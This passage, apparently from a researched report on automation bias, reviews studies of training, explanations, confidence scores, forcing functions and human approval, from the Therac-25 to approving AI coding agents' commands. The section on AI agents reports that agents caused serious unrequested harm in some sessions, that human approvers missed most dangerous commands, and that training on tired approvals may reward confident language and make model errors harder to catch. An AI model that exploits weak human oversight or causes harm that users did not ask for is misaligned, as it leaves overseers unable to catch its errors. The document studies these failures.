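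An experiment for the US road-safety agency came closer to measuring the effect of instructions. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) had 96 people drive a car that could steer and control its speed. They varied how well the steering worked and, separately, how capable the training made the system sound. On public roads, drivers told the system was highly capable were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whether or not it was. On a test track, the drivers then alternated ordinary driving with texting and watching video, until the car drifted out of its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly appeared ahead. Neither the training nor the car's real ability changed how quickly they responded.

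After that surprise, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, and paid less attention to the video and the texting. This agrees with the Berlin results, but every driver had a surprise, so the study can only compare behaviour before and after it, and it followed drivers only for the rest of one session. Their stated trust in the car did not fall significantly, so again behaviour changed more than opinion.

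### Is the 2010 review's claim too strong?

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments don't contradict that if "prevent" means eliminate, but they do show that training can help. Explaining the bias reduced commission errors in Skitka's second study, published before the review, and one early failure reduced them much further in the Berlin experiment, published two years after it. Dietrich Manzey worked on both the review and the Berlin experiment, and the paper on the experiment recommends considering practice with failures when training operators.

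Instructions alone seem to have a limited effect. Ordering students to verify did not significantly reduce their errors, and classroom training did not stop many of the Volvo drivers from waiting for the car to act. Experiencing a failure helped most, even though the display stayed the same, which is evidence against the view that only redesign can help. Many of those who erred had looked, which suggests that looking more is not enough either.

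The evidence on training people to use AI tools is thinner. The Pakistani trial cannot show whether its 20-hour course helped, because every physician took it. RAND cites a study of clinical decision aids in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on the aids more often than novices or experts did. A short course might therefore make some novices more likely to over-rely, but the study did not train anyone and only compared people whose knowledge of AI already differed.

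Pilots have long learned how each mode of their automation works and how it can fail, and the Straits Times article credits this with part of aviation's progress. Aircraft and procedures changed over the same decades, so the improvement cannot be attributed to training alone.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The experiment would have to vary the training and the display separately, as Russell and colleagues did with what drivers were told and what the car could do. One group of professionals could get no special training, a second could hear an explanation of automation bias, and a third could practise with failures. Half of each group would use the ordinary screen, and half would use one that marks contradictions between the aid and the raw readings. Everyone would then work with an aid that is right until it fails once.

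Each person can take the decisive test only once, because meeting a failure is itself training. To find out whether the benefit lasts, the researchers would need separate people for a test the next day and a test six months later, which makes 12 groups. The practice groups would also have to split, with half facing the kind of failure they had rehearsed and half facing a new one, which makes 16. If 20% of untrained people would follow the wrong advice, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives

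$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.95)}{(0.20 - 0.05)^2} \approx 72$$

people per group, or about 1,150 in all. The largest of the experiments described in this section had 144.

If practice still helped people on the ordinary screen catch the failure after six months, the case for training users would be strong. If only the groups with the better screen caught it by then, the money should go to redesign. The researchers would also have to count how often each group rejected correct advice, which none of the training experiments described above reported.

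## Do explanations and forced pauses help people catch machine errors?

Designers have more often changed decision aids in ways other than marking contradictions on the screen, as in that proposed experiment. They attach an explanation to the advice, display the program's confidence, or put the source evidence next to the answer. Some add a forcing function, which makes the user do something, such as commit to an answer, before going on. An explanation should help people who would check the advice if checking were easier, while a forced pause should help people who accept the advice before thinking about the case.

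### Heatmaps and biased advice

An explanation can reveal a bad reason behind a plausible answer. If a program diagnoses pneumonia from a part of an X-ray that has nothing to do with the lungs, a doctor who sees which part it used has reason to distrust the diagnosis. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

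Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with a program's ratings. Three of the six ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the rating. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

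The clinicians' accuracy without any program was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points of accuracy lost with the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial's margin of error runs from about three points worse with heatmaps to seven points better, so they may give modest protection, but they clearly did not solve the problem. Sarah Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what the explanation is communicating. A clinician who sees a bright patch over a bone has to work out that the model is responding to age while also diagnosing the patient.

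Other medical studies also found that explanations added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a program's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap-like explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for patients shown on a computer. A program's suggestions changed their doses, but adding a simple explanation did not make the suggestions more influential. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced them, so hospitals cannot rely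 on satisfaction surveys to choose between designs.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people worked under each condition. The program was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions, close to what people managed alone. Every aided group saw the program's answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation, which for reviews was a highlighted phrase that supported the answer.

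On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the program's answer and confidence score, and 88% with an explanation as well. The explanation made people more likely to agree with the program whether it was right or wrong. This raised their accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong, so the overall figure barely changed. The same happened with the law school questions. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the program was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the program's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less.

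Later work mostly agrees. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several kinds of explanation in a game and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, though participants finished faster. Some participants may have treated the explanation as a reason to stop looking. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

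In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the program's prediction, and then saw an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a rating scale but did not make them more accurate. This is a problem in safety-critical work because people who feel surer are less likely to ask a colleague.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

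Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that most earlier experiments had used explanations that took about as much effort to check as doing the task itself. By the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, an explanation should lead to more checking only if it reduces the effort required.

In one experiment, online workers had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a program that was right 80% of the time suggested one. The explanation was the program's route, drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so a person could check the suggestion by following the route instead of solving the maze.

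In the first of five studies, with 340 people, the drawn route reduced over-reliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where solving the maze alone took much more effort, but made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. In the second study, the program gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace for themselves. This was no better than no explanation. In the fourth study, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. These results support the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, though the sums were small.

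In the third study, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version. A program that can turn the line blue at a wall can also detect that its answer is wrong, so it could reject the answer. The drawn route without the colour change is a better model of real work, where a person can sometimes see a mistake that the program cannot detect.

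Few explanations can be checked as conclusively as a line through a maze. A heatmap over a lung scan may show that the program used the relevant area, but the diagnosis may still be wrong. More recent evidence suggests that specific explanations also help in less artificial tasks. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI systems, and explanations that pointed to particular evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between their own answer and the system's by 12%.

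### Confidence scores

People can use a confidence score to decide which answers to check first. In their experiment, Bansal and colleagues split each set of 50 reviews at the program's median confidence. The program was wrong on one of the 25 high-confidence reviews and seven of the other 25. A person who checked only the lower-confidence half would have covered seven of the eight errors.

This requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 90% are right about nine times in ten. The program's raw scores were not calibrated, so Bansal and colleagues had to correct them before the experiment. *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that modern neural networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

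People also have to use the score, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. But the physicians in the 2026 trial described earlier did better when they saw accuracy cues alongside a chatbot's advice.

Many repeated faults do not show up in a confidence score. The planning program in Panama calculated the wrong treatment time by a fixed procedure, so it had no uncertainty estimate to display.

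Bansal and colleagues also varied the explanation with the program's confidence. When its confidence was high, the screen highlighted a phrase supporting its answer, and when it was low, the screen highlighted a phrase for each side. People agreed less with the uncertain answers, as intended, but they were no more accurate overall. The program was right on 18 of the 25 uncertain reviews, so people who doubted it had more chances to reject a correct answer than to catch a wrong one.

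### Showing the source evidence

Source evidence lets people check an answer against something other than the program's own reasoning, but people often ignore it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people given AI answers with links to sources clicked at least one link only 22–28% of the time.

Warren and colleagues therefore put the evidence on the same screen. They asked 208 online workers to assess eight factual claims each. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and a certainty percentage, and participants could click to open the two documents it had used. One group also saw a written argument for the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

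People in every group relied on the documents and rated them the most useful information on the screen. They used them less often when they also had a written explanation, and returned to them mainly when the explanation seemed incomplete or flawed. A fluent explanation can therefore keep people from reading the evidence it is meant to summarise.

In a trial run with five people, the researchers asked whether a claim was true and set no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the program. Reading everything is a very good check, but it means the program saves no work. The researchers then changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim.

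*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports confidence ratings from an experiment with the same design. The type of explanation did not affect how confident people were in their decisions. Their confidence averaged about 5.8 on a seven-point scale when the program was right and 5.7 when it was wrong, so it gave almost no indication of whether they had been misled.

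The documents in Warren and colleagues' experiment came from a research collection of fact-checked claims, so they were a more independent check than the sources the dermatology tool selected itself.

### Answering first, waiting and withheld advice

Forcing functions in decision-making began in medicine and aviation, with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three forcing functions for AI advice. The first made people answer before they saw the advice, then let them change their answer. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

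The analysis covered 199 online workers, who were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated program identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the pictures. Some people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with a confidence score. Others used the program with one of the three forcing functions, and some had no program.

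| | No program | Explanation | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the program was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the program, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. They did about equally well, so waiting may work as well as answering first, although the experiment was too small to detect minor differences.

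Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, because people with forcing functions did worse when the program was right. The averages in the table imply that they chose the right ingredient in about 67% of those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. On these figures, a forcing function gains 19 correct answers per 100 cases of wrong advice and loses five per 100 cases of right advice, so it improves total accuracy only if the program is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The five-point loss is a rough estimate, and the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If it holds, improving the program weakens the argument for using a forcing function every time, unless the program's rare errors are much more harmful than the extra errors people make with forcing functions.

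Newer studies make forcing functions look less dependable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the effect of biased advice. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

The effect of answering first also varies between groups of doctors. The physicians who used the dermatology tool and the German dermatologists all answered before they saw the advice, but the physicians often gave up right answers for wrong advice, while the German dermatologists ignored most of the advice, good or bad. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* suggests that confidence is one reason. For each additional point of confidence in their first answer, people's odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation fell by about 42%. Answering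 first therefore helps confident people keep their answers, even when those answers are wrong.

A program can also withhold part of its advice, so that people have to complete the reasoning themselves and may then notice a mistake. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Both groups received a suggested solution, and partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The evidence is mixed, though. *AI Watchdog* describes a result in which partial solutions worked better than no explanation but less well than complete ones.

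The program can also withhold its advice on some cases. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which selectively withholding recommendations reduced automation bias. This works only if the program can identify which of its recommendations are likely to be wrong and users know when one has been withheld. Otherwise, a radiologist may take a blank space to mean that the scan is clear, and make an omission error instead of a commission error.

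### Machines that question the user

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, separate two forms of automation bias, much as Skitka did for the students in the flight simulation. In the weak form, a person follows the program without consulting readily available evidence. In the strong form, the person follows the program despite knowing of contrary evidence. They regard the first as a kind of negligence and the second as giving up one's own judgement.

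They illustrate the strong form with an experienced radiologist whose program classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has irregular edges and knows that the patient smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs, but discharges the patient because the program is supposed to be more accurate.

For such cases, Jovchevski and colleagues support "reflection machines", which ask questions about the advice. One might ask the radiologist why the program reached its conclusion or what else could explain the image, or point out that the patient is unusual. They also support "defeaters", signals that give a reason to doubt the advice. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the advice, and a rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion. On the Royal Majesty, the letters on the GPS receiver were an undercutting defeater, but they were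 too small to notice. An alarm comparing GPS with Loran-C would have been a rebutting defeater.

Jovchevski and colleagues make a philosophical argument and report no experiment. The closest test among the studies above is Bansal and colleagues' screen with a phrase for each side, which lowered agreement but did not raise accuracy. Both phrases came from the same review, however, whereas a rebutting defeater could draw on laboratory results that the program had not used.

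The distinction between weak and strong automation bias is useful for choosing a design, but it does not cover everyone who accepts wrong advice. Some of the Berlin students fit neither form, because they checked the evidence but did not notice that it contradicted the advice. A specific question such as "What was the nitrogen flow?" might have helped them more than a general prompt to reflect.

Jovchevski and colleagues also have to explain what is wrong with deferring to a program that is usually better than the user. The German dermatologists, for example, would have done better by copying every suggestion. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that a person can reasonably trust a program overall despite an occasional error. They object to people who keep deferring as contrary evidence accumulates, and to doctors whose only justification for a grave decision is that the program has usually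 been right. But users often never learn that the program was wrong, so they may not see the evidence that should change their minds.

People could over-rely on reflection machines too. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the risk is smaller because these machines ask questions instead of supplying answers. This is only partly convincing, because a machine that points out an inconsistency in the data is making a factual claim, which can be wrong. Users may also start to take the lack of a difficult question as a sign that the case is safe.

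### Time, annoyance and habit

The time added depends on the design. Explanations may add very little. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians took 17.2 seconds per scan with a program's estimate and 19.6 seconds when an explanation accompanied it, a difference that could be due to chance. A 30-second wait would add half an hour a day for someone who reads 60 scans, and it is impractical for a pilot who has only seconds to act. The wait could be limited to the less certain half of the program's answers, which included seven of the eight errors in Bansal and colleagues' reviews.

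In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 on a five-point scale with a forcing function and 3.78 with plain explanations, which is not a reliable difference. They found the forcing functions more complex, but their dislike was milder than summaries of the study often suggest. When the program was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that buys the aid its staff prefer may choose the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

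The researchers also divided people by how much they enjoy demanding thought. Among those who enjoy it more, forcing functions reduced agreement with wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove from 77% to 57%. Among the others, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, which could have been chance. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing functions mostly help people who already like to think hard. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because when the program was wrong, the others also chose the right ingredient to remove more often with a forcing function (26%) than without one (9%).

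None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when a forced pause becomes routine. Buçinca and colleagues' participants spent about 15 minutes on the study. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat, and that doctors performing colonoscopies respond less to a program's prompts over a sequence of procedures. A doctor who must type a diagnosis before seeing the program's may eventually type anything just to reach the next screen. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest varying the questions and basing follow-up questions on the user's answers, but that takes more of the user's time.

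### What a trial in real work would measure

Almost all the evidence on these designs comes from online workers or from professionals reading cases on a screen. A trial in real work would compare the same aid with two screens, one plain and one with the new design, and preferably include a group with no aid. It would need to measure:

- how many wrong recommendations staff followed, and how many right ones they rejected
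- how long each case took, including the time staff spent checking, and how many cases they left unresolved
- both of these in the first weeks and again after several months, when the design is no longer new
- what happened to the patients, or in other industries how many accidents and near misses followed.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose most of these measures for hospitals and describe two Kenyan studies that show why a trial needs all of them. In 16 primary care clinics, reviewers examined 1,469 visits in which a language model had advised staff. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations reached the final patient record. In 118 visits, the risk already present was fully mitigated. A later randomized trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure at 14 days. Patient outcomes alone could not show whether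 the aid changed nothing or its benefits and harms cancelled out.

Researchers cannot deliberately give real patients wrong advice, so they would have to wait for the program to make mistakes and have reviewers identify them without knowing what the staff had decided. In the Kenyan clinics, 58% of the harmful recommendations reached the record. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 58% to 43% needs about 170 harmful recommendations in each group. If the program gave harmful advice as often as it did in Kenya, that would take about 2,200 visits per group. If it gave harmful advice in only 1% of visits, it would take 17,000. The trial would need even more visits because each clinician's decisions tend to be alike.

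## Does requiring human approval prevent machine errors?

In the Kenyan clinics, 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations never reached patients' records. Rules that require human approval rely on people to stop errors in this way. A person must confirm what the machine proposes before it takes effect, an arrangement companies and lawmakers often call a "human in the loop".

One argument for requiring human approval is that people have information that machines lack. The nurse who caught Felicity's overdose noticed an unfamiliar purple banner on a box of syringes, which the prescribing software could not detect. People can also stop a fault that the machine cannot detect, as one Lion Air crew did by switching off the stabiliser's motor the day before the crash. Requiring approval also leaves somebody responsible for the result.

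These are good reasons to think that a person can catch an error, but they don't show how often someone who approves a machine's actions all day will catch one.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which installed 11 of them in the US and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

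The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target. A turntable moved magnets into the beam to spread it out for electron treatment, or the target and a filter that absorbed much of the radiation for X-ray treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter, the patient would get an enormous dose. The older Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL relied mostly on software in the Therac-25.

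The operator sat outside the shielded room, typed in the prescription and pressed B to start the beam. When the software detected a problem, it either suspended the treatment, which required a full reset, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could press P to proceed, up to five times in a row. Some messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator testified to having become insensitive to the messages and having learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

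On 21 March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons, corrected the letter and pressed B to start the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a delivered dose of 6 units out of 202. The operator pressed P to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second burst hit. The operator couldn't see or hear this because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 165 to 250 Gy, compared with the 1.8 Gy prescribed.

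The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order or at a particular speed. The Therac-25 ran several routines at once, including one that read the operator's entry and set the beam and another that read the same entry and set the turntable. Once the operator had reached the bottom of the screen, the first routine spent about eight seconds setting magnets. It should have checked for corrections throughout, but a programming mistake made it check only while setting the first magnet. Leveson and Turner explain that a correction made later in those eight seconds therefore moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam at X-ray strength.

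The operator could not have found the error by reading the screen more carefully, because the screen showed the corrected prescription and marked it "verified". The low dose reading was also wrong, most likely because the radiation had exceeded what the detectors could measure.

| Date and place | What the operator saw and did | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | No record, because the printout was switched off | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
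| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Saw "no dose" and pressed P four times | Badly injured hip; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | No malfunction noted | Survived with minor disability |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | Saw an underdose and pressed P once | Died five months later |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Saw the same message and ran into the room | Died three weeks later |
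| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | Saw no dose and pressed P once | Died in April |

Approval could have limited the harm but not prevented it, because the software displayed the prompt to proceed only after the first burst. The fifth patient died after a single burst. If the five bursts at Hamilton were equal, an operator who stopped after the first would still have delivered 26 to 34 Gy, at least 13 times an ordinary treatment.

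After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment, so that the operator could not simply press P. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. The lower limit would have made no difference in the two later accidents in which operators pressed P, because they pressed it only once.

AECL also told its customers that a change to the switches that sensed the turntable's position had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The Yakima physicist later gave this claim as a reason for not suspecting an overdose in December 1985, when a patient developed striped burns. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

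The second Yakima accident had a different software cause. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was above zero. The counter could not go higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator gave the command to set the turntable during one of those passes, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

AECL finally added a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that cut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. The Therac-20 had the same data-entry fault, but it also had protective circuits, so when new students at the University of Chicago edited their entries in unusual ways, the only result was blown fuses.

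Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argued from these accidents in Military Times in March 2026 that a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". Leveson and Turner considered the operator interface a side issue, because the machine should have been safe whatever its software did. No approver could have stopped the first burst in each accident, which fits their view, but operators approved the later bursts out of habit, which fits Dickerson's.

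People did eventually find the fault. After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed. They discovered that the overdose happened only when someone edited the entry quickly. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager explained this.

### Drivers and missile crews

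The driver of a partly automated car is constantly approving what it does, because the car steers and the driver has to step in when it goes wrong. The Volvo experiment showed that even drivers with their eyes on the road may wait for the car to act. In 2016, in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel. A few weeks earlier, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, had tested the system and admitted in an email that he had missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

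Kahn and colleagues, who describe both episodes, report that US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and more driver checks through a software update. Regulators opened a new investigation four months later. These figures show that many drivers were not supervising, but not whether the cars crash more often than others.

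The US Army preferred to use its Patriot air-defence missiles in automatic mode, because crews have very little time to respond to an incoming missile. The Navy has a nearly opposite policy for similar systems. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people in coalition aircraft. In some of these incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack on a wrongly identified target. Critics said the crews' training had taught drills at the expense of judgement.

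The Navy trains the crews of its Aegis system to make the decisions themselves and to expect parts of the system to fail. In 1988, an Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. One disaster under each policy can't show which is safer, but the Vincennes case does show that a person with the final say can introduce errors as well as correct them.

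### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), published two years before the first Therac-25 overdose, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor supervisors of automation. She wrote that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Even a highly motivated person can usefully watch a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Often the company has also installed the computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator. The operator then can't check those decisions as they happen, a job Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

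Taking over is even harder. People lose manual skills and knowledge that they seldom use. An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing, and some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone taking over from a failing machine has no such time to prepare, and something unusual is probably wrong with the process. That person needs more skill than a normal operator but has had less practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on skills their supervisors had learned as manual operators, and that the next generation would not have them.

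In the colonoscopy study that Sánchez describes, doctors working without AI found fewer adenomas after their clinics had adopted it than before, which fits this prediction. But the study measured only what doctors find on their own, which is what matters if the AI breaks down. It did not test whether they notice what a working AI has missed, which is an approver's job.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports an experiment closer to the approver's position. People whose AI gave them direct answers relied on it more over time, and when it began to give wrong guidance, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. They may have lost vigilance rather than skill, which would affect the remedy, because a break may restore vigilance but only practice restores skill.

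### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Coding agents often ask the user for permission before a step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe, just as most drug alerts may deserve to be overridden.

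Anthropic therefore tested whether people catch dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

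An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, which is less than half their usual rate. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone.

Anthropic sells the product and was justifying its decision to drop most of the requests. The testers were also working on code that was not their own, and might have checked a command more carefully if it could delete their own files. The company's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, but a safety system had already flagged all of these sessions, and a language model graded them.

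Users also find ways around the requests, as someone did in the Conrail locomotive by taping over the whistle. A quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code start in a mode that skips permission requests. But when the agent presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may often reject plans over taste rather than safety, but they are evidently reading them. This suggests that people do better with a few substantial decisions than with hundreds of small ones. Anthropic made the automated check the default for many subscribers in August 2026, but still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

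*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with time: "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must judge plans, commands and reasoning that arrive faster than they can read, while doing their own work. They get into the habit of approving, and because the agent does the work, they lose the skills they need to judge it. Developers may then treat the approvals as a sign of success when they train later models. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the training rewards confident language, and the next model's errors become harder to catch.

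The testers' falling refusal rate supports the point about habit. The evidence for lasting damage is more limited, and includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether months of supervising agents make someone worse at catching the agents' mistakes. The decline Anthropic measured happened within a single session, so it could be tiredness that passes overnight.

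Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it only shows that adapting will be harder.

### European law and the Minab strike

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and medicine. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before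 anyone acts on it. Separate checks are sensible because two-person crews who worked together in Skitka's experiment followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone.

The article doesn't specify how much time overseers need or what share of errors they should catch. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar complaint about rules of this kind, which list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone could do it at every decision. The duties also haven't started, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

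The Act does not cover military systems, where people can have the least time to decide. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI targeting system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

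Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

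A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. That doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people can review targets at once and may have prepared some in advance. But if the reports of outdated intelligence are right, a reviewer who studied the same outdated records for an hour could still have approved the strike.

### Whether a second machine can check the first

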